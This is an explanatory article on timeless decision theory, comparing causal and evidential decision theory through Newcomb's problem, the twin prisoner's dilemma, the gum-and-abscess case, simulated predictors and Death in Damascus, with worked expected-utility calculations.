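# Timeless decision theory and the logical link between agents running the same algorithm

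## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and the tools for analysing them

Timeless decision theory (TDT) is a theory of rational choice on which an agent should choose as if it were fixing the output of the abstract computation it is running, everywhere that computation runs. Eliezer Yudkowsky set it out in *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010), a paper for the Singularity Institute, later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. A computation here is an algorithm with all its inputs fixed, so it has exactly one output. Two calculators adding the same two numbers run a single computation in two places, so their answers must agree if both work properly. Yudkowsky proposes that a person can be related in the same way to an exact copy of herself, or to someone who predicts her by working through her reasoning, and that she should take this into account when she decides.

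Decision theory asks which act an agent should choose, given what she believes and wants. Two older theories dominate the field. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act whose causal effects have the highest expected utility. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), she chooses the act with the highest expected utility conditional on her having done it, which is roughly the act she would be gladdest to learn she had done. The two rules lead to the same act in most everyday decisions, but they differ in Newcomblike problems, where the agent's act is correlated with something that matters to her but that the act does not cause. Yudkowsky devised TDT to do better than both rules on these problems, so the case for it starts with the problems and a little mathematics that all sides share.

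### Expected utility

A utility is a number for how much an agent values an outcome. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, with each outcome weighted by its probability. Yudkowsky's example is ice cream. If chocolate has utility 10, vanilla 5 and nothing 0, then a 10% chance of chocolate is worth 1 and a 30% chance of vanilla is worth 1.5, so the agent should prefer the chance of vanilla. A 50% chance of chocolate, worth 5, beats even a 90% chance of vanilla, worth 4.5. For an act a with possible outcomes o, the general formula is

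EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) · U(o)

where Σ means adding up over all the outcomes, U(o) is the utility of an outcome, and P(o if a) is its probability if the agent does a.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* introduces the trouble with the word "if" through a student deciding whether to study for an exam. He reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass and also if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He wrongly treats his chance of passing as the same whatever he does. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives a similar case with numbers. Passing after a dull week of study has utility 1 and failing after it −8; passing after a week of fun has utility 5 and failing after it −2. The student thinks she has a 90% chance of passing if she studies and a 20% chance if she does not. The expected utility of studying is then 0.9 ×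 1 + 0.1 × (−8) = 0.1, and that of not studying is 0.2 × 5 + 0.8 × (−2) = −0.6, so she should study.

The student example is uncontroversial because studying both causes passing and is evidence of it. People disagree about cases where an act is evidence for something it does not help cause.

### Newcomb's problem

The best-known case is Newcomb's problem, which the physicist William Newcomb devised in 1960. The philosopher Robert Nozick heard it from a mutual friend three years later and published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper on a successor to TDT, gives the following version. An agent stands before two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The agent may take both boxes ("two-boxing") or only box B ("one-boxing"). A predictor whose past predictions of this kind were right 99%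 of the time has already predicted the agent's choice. She put the million in box B if she expected one-boxing and left it empty if she expected two-boxing. She has since gone away, and nothing can now change what the box holds.

| | Box B full | Box B empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only box B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Nozick saw two arguments about the choice that both look sound. The first favours taking only box B, because the predictor has very probably foreseen the agent's choice. An agent who takes only box B will therefore very probably leave with $1,000,000, while an agent who takes both boxes will very probably leave with $1,000. The second, the dominance argument, favours taking both boxes, because the million is already either in box B or not, and in either case the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than box B alone. Causal decision theorists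 rely on this second argument.

Newcomb's problem needs some further assumptions, and Radford Neal's *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026) states more of them than most papers do. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. After the predictor has filled the box or left it empty, the agent has ample time to think and is free to change her mind. She cares only about the money from this one round. Nothing else she knows, such as a first inclination towards one box, alters her estimate of how likely the prediction is to match her final choice.

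The 99% accuracy also has to hold separately for people who take one box and people who take two. If 99 people in 100 took only box B, a predictor who put a million there every time would be right 99% of the time without any skill, and an agent who took both boxes would get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky likewise stipulates that his predictor has shown she can tell the two kinds of people apart.

### The prisoner's dilemma between twins

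In a prisoner's dilemma, a stock example of game theory, two people who cannot communicate each choose to cooperate or to defect. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, and yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Yudkowsky and Soares set the game between an agent and her psychological twin. The two know that they reason in the same way and from the same considerations, but they sit in separate rooms and neither choice has any effect on the other. If both cooperate, each receives $1,000,000. If both defect, each receives $1,000. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator nothing. For the agent, then:

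| | Twin cooperates | Twin defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Defect | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The figures match those of Newcomb's problem cell for cell. *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* (2026) describes Newcomb's agent as someone who gets the box with the possible million either way and decides only whether to take the small sum as well.

Lewis (1979), in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem*, argued that the prisoner's dilemma is a version of Newcomb's problem. In his description, the prisoner can take a thousand dollars or leave it. She also gets a million if and only if the other prisoner leaves his thousand, and nothing she does now affects whether she gets it. Newcomb's problem differs only in that the million depends on a prediction that she will leave her own thousand, and Lewis removes that difference in stages. The prediction need not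 come before the choice, so long as the choice cannot affect it. Nobody even has to make a prediction, as long as the million depends on the result of some process that could support one. The best such process is simulation, which means putting a replica of the agent in a replica of her situation and seeing whether it takes the thousand. Replicas may be good or poor, and the most readily available one is another person in the same predicament, namely the other prisoner.

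Lewis would take the thousand in both problems, however reliable the predictor and however alike the prisoners. He argues that declining it because the predictor is reliable is the same view as declining it because one's partner is like-minded.

José Luis Bermúdez challenged Lewis's identification of the prisoner's dilemma with Newcomb's problem, and Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, defends Lewis against him. Neal thinks that the prisoner's dilemma is closer to an "impersonal" variant of Newcomb's problem, which he devised to make causal reasoning about such cases easier to follow. The argument over TDT doesn't need Lewis's full thesis, though, because the formulas of CDT and EDT use only three facts about the twin version: the payoffs are those of Newcomb's problem, the agent's act has no effect on the other player, and she strongly expects the two choices to match.

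### Chewing gum and throat abscesses

In some Newcomblike problems the correlation seems to deserve no weight at all. Suppose that people who chew gum die of throat abscesses far more often than people who do not, and that researchers then discover why. A gene called CGTA makes its carriers prone to abscesses and also inclines them to chew gum, while the gum itself kills the bacteria that form abscesses. Yudkowsky, who made up the case, gives these death rates:

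| | Chew gum | Do not chew gum |
|---|---|---|
| With the gene | 89% | 99% |
| Without the gene | 8% | 11% |

Chewing gum lowers the risk by ten percentage points for carriers and by three for everyone else. But a friend who heard that you had started chewing it would still have reason to worry, because most people who chew gum are carriers.

Nozick's 1969 paper already contained a problem of this type. Yudkowsky calls the type Solomon's problem, after a story in Gibbard and Harper's *Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (1981, first published in 1978). King Solomon wants to send for another man's wife. He knows that rulers without charisma often do such things and often face revolts, but that their sneaky bearing, not the affairs, causes the revolts. In a more familiar version, an arterial lesion causes both a love of smoking and lung cancer. Yudkowsky avoided the smoking example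 because smoking does cause cancer in real life, and people tend to let what they know override a puzzle's premises.

### Causal diagrams, screening off and intervention

The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed a notation that keeps correlation and causation apart. A causal diagram has one point for each variable and an arrow from each cause to its direct effects. Yudkowsky explains it with a slippery sidewalk. The season influences whether it rains and whether somebody turns on the sprinkler, rain and sprinkler influence whether the sidewalk is wet, and wetness influences whether it is slippery:

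season → rain → wet → slippery

season → sprinkler → wet → slippery

The diagram fixes how the probability of a complete state of affairs breaks up into factors. There is one factor for each variable, and it depends only on that variable's direct causes (the upright bar means "given"):

P(season, rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(wet | rain, sprinkler) · P(slippery | wet)

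Yudkowsky's illustrative figures give a probability of 25% × 80% × 30% × 99% × 80%, or a little under 5%, that it is summer, no rain falls, the sprinkler is on, the sidewalk is wet and the sidewalk is slippery.

The final factor contains wetness but not the season. Someone who already knows that the sidewalk is wet learns nothing more about its slipperiness by learning the season, so wetness *screens off* the season from slipperiness. In general, one fact screens off a second from a third when someone who knows the first learns nothing more about the third by learning the second. Common causes also screen off their effects from one another. Over a whole year, rain and sprinkler use are correlated because both depend on the season, but someone who knows the season learns nothing more about one from the other.

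Seeing a wet sidewalk makes rain more probable. Emptying a bucket over the sidewalk does not. To represent the bucket, Pearl deletes the arrows that lead into "wet", sets that variable by hand and lets the change pass only to its effects. This is an *intervention*, and he writes it with the word "do". The factor for wetness drops out, and the rest stay as they were:

P(season, rain, sprinkler, slippery | do(wet)) = P(season) · P(rain | season) · P(sprinkler | season) · P(slippery | wet)

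In this example, the probability of rain on a summer day is 20%. Pouring a bucket of water on the sidewalk leaves that probability unchanged, whereas seeing a wet sidewalk would raise it. Both change the probability that the sidewalk is slippery.

### The two formulas, and Newcomb's problem under each

With this notation EDT and CDT take one line each:

EDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) · U(o)

CDT: EU(a) = Σ P(o | do(a)) · U(o)

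EDT and CDT use the same utilities and add them up in the same way, but they use different probabilities. An agent who follows EDT treats her own act as evidence, like the sight of the wet sidewalk, and may infer both its causes and its effects. An agent who follows CDT treats her act like the bucket and infers only its effects.

The causal rule is older than Pearl's notation. In a 1972 letter to Lewis, Robert Stalnaker suggested that an agent should weigh outcomes by the probability of the conditional "if I were to do a, then o would happen". Gibbard and Harper developed and published the idea. They called the evidential sum an act's "value", which measures how welcome the news of the act would be, and the causal sum its "utility", which measures how well the act serves the agent's goals. They held that the causal sum is the genuine expected utility. Philosophers have since formulated several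 other versions of CDT, which, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, recommend the same acts wherever their background assumptions hold.

The causal diagram for Newcomb's problem starts from the agent's predisposition, the frame of mind that the predictor studied. One arrow runs from the predisposition to her act and another to the prediction. A third runs from the prediction to the contents of box B. Her payoff depends on both her act and the contents, but no arrow runs from the act to the contents.

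An EDT agent conditions on her act. The thought "I take one box" tells her something about her predisposition, and so about the prediction and the box. With a 99% predictor, and with utility equal to dollars, she gets:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

She takes one box. (Yudkowsky and Soares at one point print $999,000 for the larger figure, which is a slip; they give $990,000 for the same sum later on.)

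The theories can disagree even when the predictor is barely better than a coin toss. If the predictor is right with probability R, one box is worth R × $1,000,000, and two boxes are worth $1,000 plus (1 − R) × $1,000,000, so one box is worth more when R exceeds 0.5005. Lewis derived a general form of this threshold, in which the average reliability for the two choices has to exceed (1 + r)/2, where r is the ratio of the small prize to the large one. The theories can also disagree when a fellow prisoner resembles the agent only slightly, which is why Lewis could call prisoners' dilemmas the most down-to-earth Newcomb problems available. The threshold rises with r, however. If the small prize were worth half the large one, the other prisoner would have to match the agent's choice more than 75% of the time.

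A CDT agent intervenes on her act. That cuts the arrow from her predisposition, so the act no longer carries any information about the box. Let p be her probability that box B is full, whatever it may be:

One box: p × $1,000,000

Two boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth exactly $1,000 more for every value of p, so she takes both. A good predictor will have foreseen this, so she will usually find box B empty and leave with $1,000. The calculation works the same way in the twin dilemma, with "the twin cooperates" replacing "box B is full". If the agent is 99% confident that her twin will choose as she does, EDT leads her to cooperate and CDT leads her to defect.

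To calculate the risks in the gum problem, suppose also that 90% of people who chew gum carry the gene, that 10% of those who abstain carry it, and that the two groups are equally large. An EDT agent conditions on her act, so she puts her risk of death at 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8%, or about 81%, if she chews, and at 0.1 × 99% + 0.9 × 11%, or about 20%, if she abstains. She therefore abstains, unless she can already tell from her craving, or lack of one, whether she has the gene. This exception is the idea behind a reply that philosophers call the tickle defence. A CDT agent keeps the probability of the gene at 50% either way. Her risk is then 48.5% if she chews and 55% if she abstains, so she chews.

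Most people agree with CDT that the agent should chew the gum, but many also agree with EDT that she should take one box. Gibbard and Harper remarked in passing that the two problems have the same structure. If they are right, anyone who chews the gum must also take both boxes. Yudkowsky wanted a theory on which the agent chews the gum, takes one box and cooperates with her twin. He therefore needed to distinguish the gene from the predictor in a way that neither existing theory does, since EDT treats both as correlated with the act and CDT treats both as unaffected by it.

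## Causal decision theory and the reasons for moving beyond it

Causal decision theorists see no difference between the gene and the predictor that should matter to a choice. In both problems, something the agent can no longer affect settles the large stake, and she then decides whether to accept a small additional benefit. For this reason, causal theorists would chew the gum and take both boxes.

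### The case for taking both boxes

Their reason is the dominance principle. If an agent prefers act A to act B whether or not some fact holds, and her choice cannot causally affect that fact, she should choose A. The principle applies to Newcomb's problem but not to the student who saw no point in studying, since studying affects whether he passes.

Nozick illustrated the argument by supposing that box B has no back and that a friend of the agent sits behind it. The friend may not speak, but the agent knows that the friend would advise taking both boxes, whether she sees a million dollars or nothing. Likewise, a friend who had read the results of the agent's genetic test would advise the agent to chew gum, whatever the results were.

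Nozick took both boxes, and he challenged one-boxers to name the difference that makes it right to follow dominance in the gum problem but not in Newcomb's problem. Nozick also warned, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes at length, that their failure to name one would not settle the matter, because anyone who thinks the two problems are alike still has to explain why people find the gum problem clear and Newcomb's problem unclear.

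One-boxers usually answer by asking why two-boxers aren't rich if they are so rational. Gibbard and Harper replied that if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality, then "irrationality will be richly rewarded". James Joyce defended a similar view in *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999). As Yudkowsky and Soares summarise it, refusing to smoke in the lesion version of the gum problem is plainly irrational, and taking one box is irrational by analogy. We should not think less of an agent because she has met a predictor who punishes people with rational dispositions. On this view, the two-boxer never had a choice between a million dollars and a thousand, because by the time she chose, she could only add $1,000 to whatever box B held.

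Yudkowsky and Soares accept this as a fair reply to someone who takes one box and also refuses to smoke, since that person's rule already looks doubtful on other grounds. Against a theory that recommends taking one box and smoking, they say, the reply assumes what it has to prove. They also deny that dominance is neutral between theories. Anyone who compares two acts "whatever is in the box" has already decided to hold the contents fixed while imagining a different act. Taking one box comes out better if the match between prediction and act is held fixed instead. This is correct as a point of logic, but the argument about the friend behind the box keeps much of its force. The contents really are fixed by the time the agent chooses, so defenders of a rival theory have to explain why the agent should imagine them varying.

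### Radford Neal's realistic predictors

EDT and CDT disagree about Newcomb's problem even when predictions are right only slightly more than half the time, so the problem does not need a superhuman predictor. Neal thinks people judge the problem badly because they have no concrete picture of how the predictor works. He therefore describes a predictor who needs only present-day methods, plenty of money and few scruples.

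This predictor sorts people by ordinary facts, such as birthplace, height, brain size and whether they have taken a philosophy course. Groups differ on average in almost everything, so they presumably differ in how often they take one box. In one of Neal's examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% do. If the predictor always guessed the majority choice of a person's group, she would be right about 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. She can be right about 77.0% of each by predicting one-boxing for everyone in the smaller group and for a random 13.9% of the larger one.

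She cannot learn these rates by asking people what they would do, because answers to hypothetical questions are unreliable. She has to stage fake trials, with bribed witnesses to vouch for her accuracy, and keep changing the advertised accuracy until she can achieve it. An experiment that the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky reported in 1992 gives some idea of how accurate predictions can be. They told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their earlier answers in the session. No such program existed, but 65% took one box. A simple rule applied to the earlier answers would have correctly identified 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal notes that these figures are probably too high, because the researchers chose the rule using the same 40 people's answers.

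A participant also must not know both her category and how the predictor treats it, because she would then already know how likely the million is. She would learn nothing more from her choice, and EDT would also lead her to take both boxes. Neal works through many combinations of what a participant might know. If she does not know her category, or knows nothing that sets it apart from the others, she should expect the predictor to be right about her as often as about anyone else. In other cases her estimate changes, often only slightly. In one calculation, the predictor is right 70% of the time overall and the two categories hold 60% and 40% of the population. A member of the larger category should then expect an accuracy of 72.7%, and a member of the smaller one 66.0%. Neal grants that nobody may ever stage such a problem, but he needs only a version that people can imagine without anything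 fantastic in it.

Before he gives his verdict he simplifies the set-up further. In his "impersonal" variant the predictor makes a single prediction for the whole population. If most people would take one box, she puts a million dollars in everyone's box B, and if most would take two, she leaves every box B empty. Suppose participants know that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, and at first think the two equally likely. A participant who considers herself typical can learn something from her own choice. The probability that box B is full, given that she takes only that box, is

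(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

and given that she takes both boxes it is 0.2. EDT therefore values one box at $800,000 and two boxes at $201,000. But if anyone in this population finds a million dollars in box B, everyone does, and those who took both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those who took one. The question "why aren't you rich?" has no force here, because the two-boxers *are* the richer ones.

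Neal argues that the standard problem, with predictions based on categories, differs from this mainly in having more complicated causes. He imagines a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and kinship. A predictor who may have seen church membership lists, library records or bowling scores is right 80% of the time. A participant cannot tell which of these differences connects her choice with the prediction. Neal says that if she knew, she would see that she should take both boxes, whatever the connections were, so she should take both even without knowing.

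The philosopher John Pollock made much the same argument in 2010, about a predictor who relies on a single gene. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), objects that the agent faces a different problem once she learns which variant of the gene she carries. Her act is evidence of what is in the box only until she learns this, so it may be rational to choose differently before and after. Neal answers mainly with a simpler case. Suppose that everyone wants to smoke and knows all the facts, and that the lesion makes people smoke by changing how they reason about decisions. An agent then cannot infer in advance from her cravings whether she has the lesion, so her choice is real evidence about it. Neal thinks she should still smoke, but a committed evidential theorist could disagree.

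A defender of TDT can accept much of this. A predictor who consults church membership lists does not follow the agent's reasoning, and in that respect she is more like the gene than like the predictor Yudkowsky has in mind. Any remaining link to that reasoning comes through the people who supplied her statistics, some of whom may have reasoned as the agent does.

### When the predictor simulates the agent

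Neal reaches the opposite verdict about predictors who are almost never wrong. To be right 99.99% of the time about human beings, he argues, a predictor would have to simulate their thoughts in detail, since a choice can turn on a stray memory or a broken pencil. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person, and nobody knows whether a good enough one is possible. But if it is, and if a simulated mind is conscious, then a participant who is thinking the problem over cannot tell whether she is the real person or the simulation. Her choice has different effects in the two cases. A real participant takes the boxes, while a simulated one determines whether the predictor fills box B. The real participant's payoffs are then:

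| | You are real; the simulation takes one box | You are real; the simulation takes both | You are simulated; the real person takes one box | You are simulated; the real person takes both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,001,000 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 | $0 | $1,000 |

Neither act dominates any more. If the participant is real, taking one box costs $1,000 whatever the simulation did. If she is the simulation, taking one box brings the real person $1,000,000 whatever that person does. With an even chance of being either, the causal advantage of taking one box is

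0.5 × (−$1,000) + 0.5 × $1,000,000 = $499,500

so a CDT agent takes one box. Neal concludes that the strong intuition in favour of one-boxing against a near-perfect predictor does not count against CDT, because CDT agrees with it in the only situation where such a predictor could exist.

This result depends on two further assumptions. First, the simulated participant must care what happens to the real one. If she cared only about herself, she would choose as though she were real, since her choice could not benefit her otherwise, and CDT would again lead her to take both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone who may well be the real person. Second, the simulation must be conscious. If it were not, a participant could infer from her own consciousness that she was real, and Neal would then take both boxes, as he would if the prediction were based on categories. The right choice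 would therefore depend on whether the simulation was conscious, even if the accuracy and the payoffs stayed the same. TDT does not need the second assumption, because it requires only that the predictor's process carry out the agent's computation.

The argument also gives a CDT agent no reason to cooperate with her twin, because both players in that game are real and each wants money for herself. Whichever player she is, she gains $1,000 by defecting.

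Neal also considers a predictor who runs three simulations and predicts whatever the majority choose. The participant's best plan is to take one box with a probability of about 99.983% and both boxes otherwise, which earns eight cents more on average than always taking one box. He infers that the real and simulated participants are not a single person who must always choose alike. This is compatible with TDT, because if all four calculate the same probability and then randomize independently, an agent who chooses that shared probability arrives at the same plan.

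### Binding oneself in advance

Yudkowsky answers Nozick's challenge by moving the decision to an earlier time. Suppose an agent can make an irrevocable resolution before the predictor examines her. Her resolution causally affects the prediction, so a CDT agent values the two possible resolutions just as an EDT agent values the two acts, and she resolves to take only one box. Now suppose she can make a similar resolution never to chew gum. She already has the gene or lacks it, so giving up gum would only raise her risk of death, and she refuses. So even a CDT agent treats the two problems differently if she meets them early enough.

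A causal theorist can agree with all of this and still deny that it bears on the original choice. Yudkowsky illustrates this reply with a game that the philosopher Edward McClennen devised. Row moves first and chooses whether to cooperate, and Column responds. Column does better by exploiting Row whatever Row has done. Row foresees this and plays safe, so each of them gets 2, although they could have had 4 and 3. Column would gladly give something up to bind himself not to exploit Row, as long as Row could see the commitment. He would do so to influence Row, and his preferences among outcomes would stay the same, whereas Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast because he expects his preferences to change. In the same way, a CDT agent who binds herself to one box always prefers $1,001,000 to $1,000,000, and she binds herself to influence the predictor, which she can no longer do once it has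 moved.

Yudkowsky replies that the outcome does not depend on when the agent decides. People who resolved beforehand to take one box become millionaires, and so do people who decide in front of the boxes. The causal theorist will say that the first group caused their good fortune and the second merely received it. Yudkowsky admits that this returns the argument to the original disagreement. Still, he has found the kind of difference Nozick asked for, since the predictor, unlike the gene, responds to how the agent is disposed to choose. The two sides dispute whether that difference should count after the prediction has been made.

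### An agent that can rewrite itself

A program that can edit its own code can commit itself to a future choice without special willpower. Yudkowsky considers an agent that follows causal decision theory (CDT) and expects to meet Newcomb's predictor. The agent can edit its rule so that it still maximises causal expected utility, except in Newcomb's problem, where it takes only box B. By its own standard, it should make this edit, because doing so causes the predictor to fill box B. The agent might prefer some third rule to both, but it does not want to keep its current one. CDT therefore lacks *reflective consistency*, which a decision theory has if its followers would not choose to replace it with another.

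What the agent would switch to is stranger than a simple preference for one box. According to Yudkowsky and Soares, CDT advises an agent to stop using CDT in future dilemmas and to go on using it in those already under way. Suppose that it is noon and that the agent is about to fix its rule for the afternoon. One predictor scanned it at 11:00 and has filled or emptied her box B. A second will scan it at 13:00 and then do the same. Both are right 99% of the time, and at 15:00 the agent will play an ordinary Newcomb game with each. If p is its probability that the first predictor's box is full, the agent calculates at noon:

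| Rule for the afternoon | Game with the 11:00 predictor | Game with the 13:00 predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Take one box | p × $1,000,000 | $990,000 |
| Take both boxes | p × $1,000,000 + $1,000 | $11,000 |

The agent can still affect the second prediction but not the first, so it writes itself a rule to take both boxes from the predictor who scanned it before noon and one box from the predictor who scans it afterwards. The first predictor will very probably have foreseen this. On average, agents that adopt the mixed rule leave with $11,000 + $990,000 = $1,001,000, while agents that take one box in both games leave with $1,980,000. At 15:00 the two games look alike except for the time of the scan, and the agent would have taken both boxes from the second predictor too if she had scanned it at 11:59.

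Yudkowsky and Soares report that some causal theorists accept this result, citing Simon Burgess's paper *The Newcomb Problem* (2004) and a 2015 conversation with Joyce. Both hold that inconsistency over time can be rational. This position is defensible because at noon the agent can affect one box but not the other, and a theory that tells agents to attend to what they can affect should treat the two differently. The time of the scan seems arbitrary only to someone who already thinks that causal influence is the wrong thing to track.

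Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to call a decision procedure "rational" only if it endorses its own use. They credit CDT with exposing its own flaw, but they do not think a theory can be the right account of rational choice if it advises people to abandon it as soon as possible. The disagreement is partly about what "rational" means. Yudkowsky also concedes that an agent may have good reason to drop a sound rule, for instance if someone threatens her child unless she does. CDT's advice to modify oneself therefore counts against it only if Newcomb's problem is fair, meaning that the payoffs depend on what agents do and not on how they decide.

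He mentions one kind of causal agent that would not rewrite itself. Isaac Asimov once said that he would take only box A, which held a thousand dollars. An agent equally proud of its reasoning might refuse any bribe to change it. Its decision rule would then be stable, but only because the agent valued the rule more than anything it could gain by following it.

### Death in Damascus

In Newcomb's problem, a causal theorist can say that one act is better whatever the prediction was. Gibbard and Harper discussed a case in which neither act is better regardless of the prediction. A man meets Death in Damascus, and Death says he will come for the man the next day. The man flees to Aleppo and finds Death waiting there, because Death's appointment book had listed Aleppo all along.

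In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of the story, Death predicts people perfectly and has already written down the city. The agent values survival at $1,000,000, and fleeing costs her $1,000.

| | Death is in Damascus | Death is in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Flee to Aleppo | $999,000 | −$1,000 |

She will die wherever she goes, so it seems sensible to stay at home and save the $1,000, but a CDT agent will not settle on this. Let q be her probability that Death will be in Damascus. She values staying at (1 − q) × $1,000,000 and fleeing at q × $1,000,000 − $1,000. If she expects to stay, she should expect Death in Damascus, so q is high and she prefers to flee. Once she expects to flee, q is low and she prefers to stay. She knows that a friend who could read Death's book would always tell her to go to the other city, but that advice doesn't help her.

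Frank Arntzenius proposed a way out of the loop in 2008, and Joyce developed one in *Regret and Instability in Causal Decision Theory* (2012). The agent should settle into a state of uncertainty about her own choice that remains stable when she reflects on it. In Joyce's version she adjusts her beliefs until she is indifferent between the acts that she might still perform. The two values are equal when

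(1 − q) × $1,000,000 = q × $1,000,000 − $1,000

which gives q = 0.5005. Since Death will be wherever she is, she must also be 50.05% confident that she will stay and 49.95% confident that she will flee. She can then let some process that she cannot predict herself, such as a pseudorandom number generator, pick the city with those odds. Death can predict the generator, so she dies anyway, and nearly half the time she has also wasted $1,000 on the journey.

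This procedure does give CDT a definite answer. But Yudkowsky and Soares add an offer that it does not help with. For $1, the agent may buy a coin whose fall is truly random, so that even Death cannot foresee it. If she lets the coin choose the city, she has a 50% chance of living. A CDT agent works out the value of the coin, before its price, as

0.5 × (1 − q) × $1,000,000 + 0.5 × (q × $1,000,000 − $1,000) = $499,500

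whatever q may be. That is simply the average of what she thinks staying and fleeing are worth, so it can never exceed the better of the two. At Joyce's equilibrium she values each of them at exactly $499,500 as well. (The paper's figure of $500,500 results from counting staying as a gain of $1,000 instead of counting fleeing as a cost.) The coin therefore seems to her to add nothing, and she keeps her dollar. She does this although she believes, as firmly as anyone, that she is certain to die without the coin and has an even chance of living with it.

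Of the arguments against CDT so far, this is the hardest to answer by saying that the predictor rewards irrationality, because Death kills everyone he finds and anyone can buy the coin. The agent loses her chance to escape because she values her options as if Death's location were independent of hers, though she knows it isn't. Ahmed has raised a similar objection. Yudkowsky and Soares trace the mistake to CDT agents imagining their own act changing while a perfect prediction of it stays the same, as if one computation could have two outputs.

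An EDT agent avoids this mistake by conditioning on her own action. She values staying at $0, fleeing at −$1,000, and using the coin at $499,499 after subtracting its price, so she buys the coin.

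## Evidential decision theory and cooperation between copies through correlation

The EDT agent buys the coin because she acts on the same probabilities that she would bet on. Evidentialists think the twin dilemma requires only ordinary conditional probabilities, with no new kind of dependence between events. If a copy of the agent will very probably do as she does, then her cooperating is evidence that the copy cooperates, which is reason enough to cooperate.

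Ahmed defends the position. For an evidentialist, he writes, "only the diagnostic bearing of acts is of practical concern", so it doesn't matter whether an act causes an outcome or is merely a symptom of it.

An example from Yudkowsky, who is not an evidentialist, shows the appeal of choosing an act for its news value. Suppose that Newcomb's predictor has filled box B in 63 of 100 past games. Besides the usual two buttons, there is a third, which takes both boxes and also bets $100 that box B is full, returning $500 if it is. A CDT agent who has not yet worked out her own decision might put the chance of a full box at 63% and value the bet at 0.63 × $500 − $100 = $215. She presses the third button and very probably loses her $100, because the predictor foresaw that she would take both boxes. An EDT agent doesn't press it, because a full box is unlikely *given that* she does.

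### How much correlation cooperation needs

The argument does not require exact copies. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* applies it to a 20-player game adapted from Douglas Hofstadter, who called this sort of cooperation "superrationality". The players cannot communicate, and each cares only about her own money. A player who cooperates gives $2 to each of the other 19, and a player who defects gives $5 to herself. If everyone cooperates, each gets $38, and if everyone defects, each gets $5. A lone defector gets $43, and a lone cooperator gets nothing. The organiser tells the players that he chose them because they think alike about such puzzles.

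Oesterheld would cooperate because his cooperating is evidence that the others will cooperate too, although no player influences another. Let c be the probability that any given other player cooperates if the agent cooperates, and d the probability that the player cooperates if the agent defects. The agent expects 38c dollars from cooperating and 5 + 38d from defecting, so under EDT the agent should cooperate whenever c − d exceeds 5/38, or about 13 percentage points. For instance, if c is 60% and d is 40%, the expected payoff is $22.80 from cooperating and $20.20 from defecting.

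However, her choice must still be correlated with the others' choices given everything else she knows. Oesterheld points out that people usually have other evidence about how others will act, so their own choice tells them little more. He therefore expects the argument to matter little between people on Earth and applies it mainly to agents in distant parts of the universe. If the agent has already seen the other 19 answers, c equals d and she defects. She would also defect against a twin she had just watched cooperate.

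Some writers who favour cooperation claim more than correlation between the copies. The essay *Can you control the past?* describes two software twins with identical inputs and concludes that each can "control" what the other does, however far apart they are. An evidentialist can recommend cooperating without making any claim about control.

### The tickle defence

The usual objection to EDT concerns its advice in the gum problem. The philosopher Ellery Eells answered this objection in the 1980s with the *tickle defence*.

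The defence assumes that the gene gets people to chew gum only by way of something they can notice in themselves, such as a craving. An agent who is wondering whether to chew can check whether she has the craving. Suppose that she does, and that this raises her probability of carrying the gene to 90%. That is bad news, but she receives it before she chooses. Among people who have the same craving, those who chew are no more likely to carry the gene than those who abstain:

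P(gene | craving, chew) = P(gene | craving, abstain)

The craving therefore screens off the act from the gene, so once she knows whether she has the craving, her choice gives her no further evidence about the gene. If she feels the craving and puts the gene at 90%, her risk of death is 0.9 × 89% + 0.1 × 8% = 80.9% if she chews and 0.9 × 99% + 0.1 × 11% = 90.2% if she abstains, so she chews. If she feels no craving and puts the gene at 10%, the risks are 16.1% and 19.8%, and she still chews.

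Eells also had an answer for the case where the agent cannot tell what she craves, called the meta-tickle defence. The agent makes a tentative decision, treats it as evidence about the gene, and reconsiders. She repeats this until further reflection no longer changes her mind. Yudkowsky objects that she may have to revise the probabilities of her own decisions sharply along the way, and that nothing guarantees the process will end.

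Eells also concluded that an EDT agent who reflects in this way takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Most decision theorists at the time thought two-boxing was rational, so they counted this in favour of the defence. But it is a problem for the idea that correlation supports cooperation between copies, because if self-knowledge screens off the act from the gene, it might also screen off the act from the prediction or from the twin's choice.

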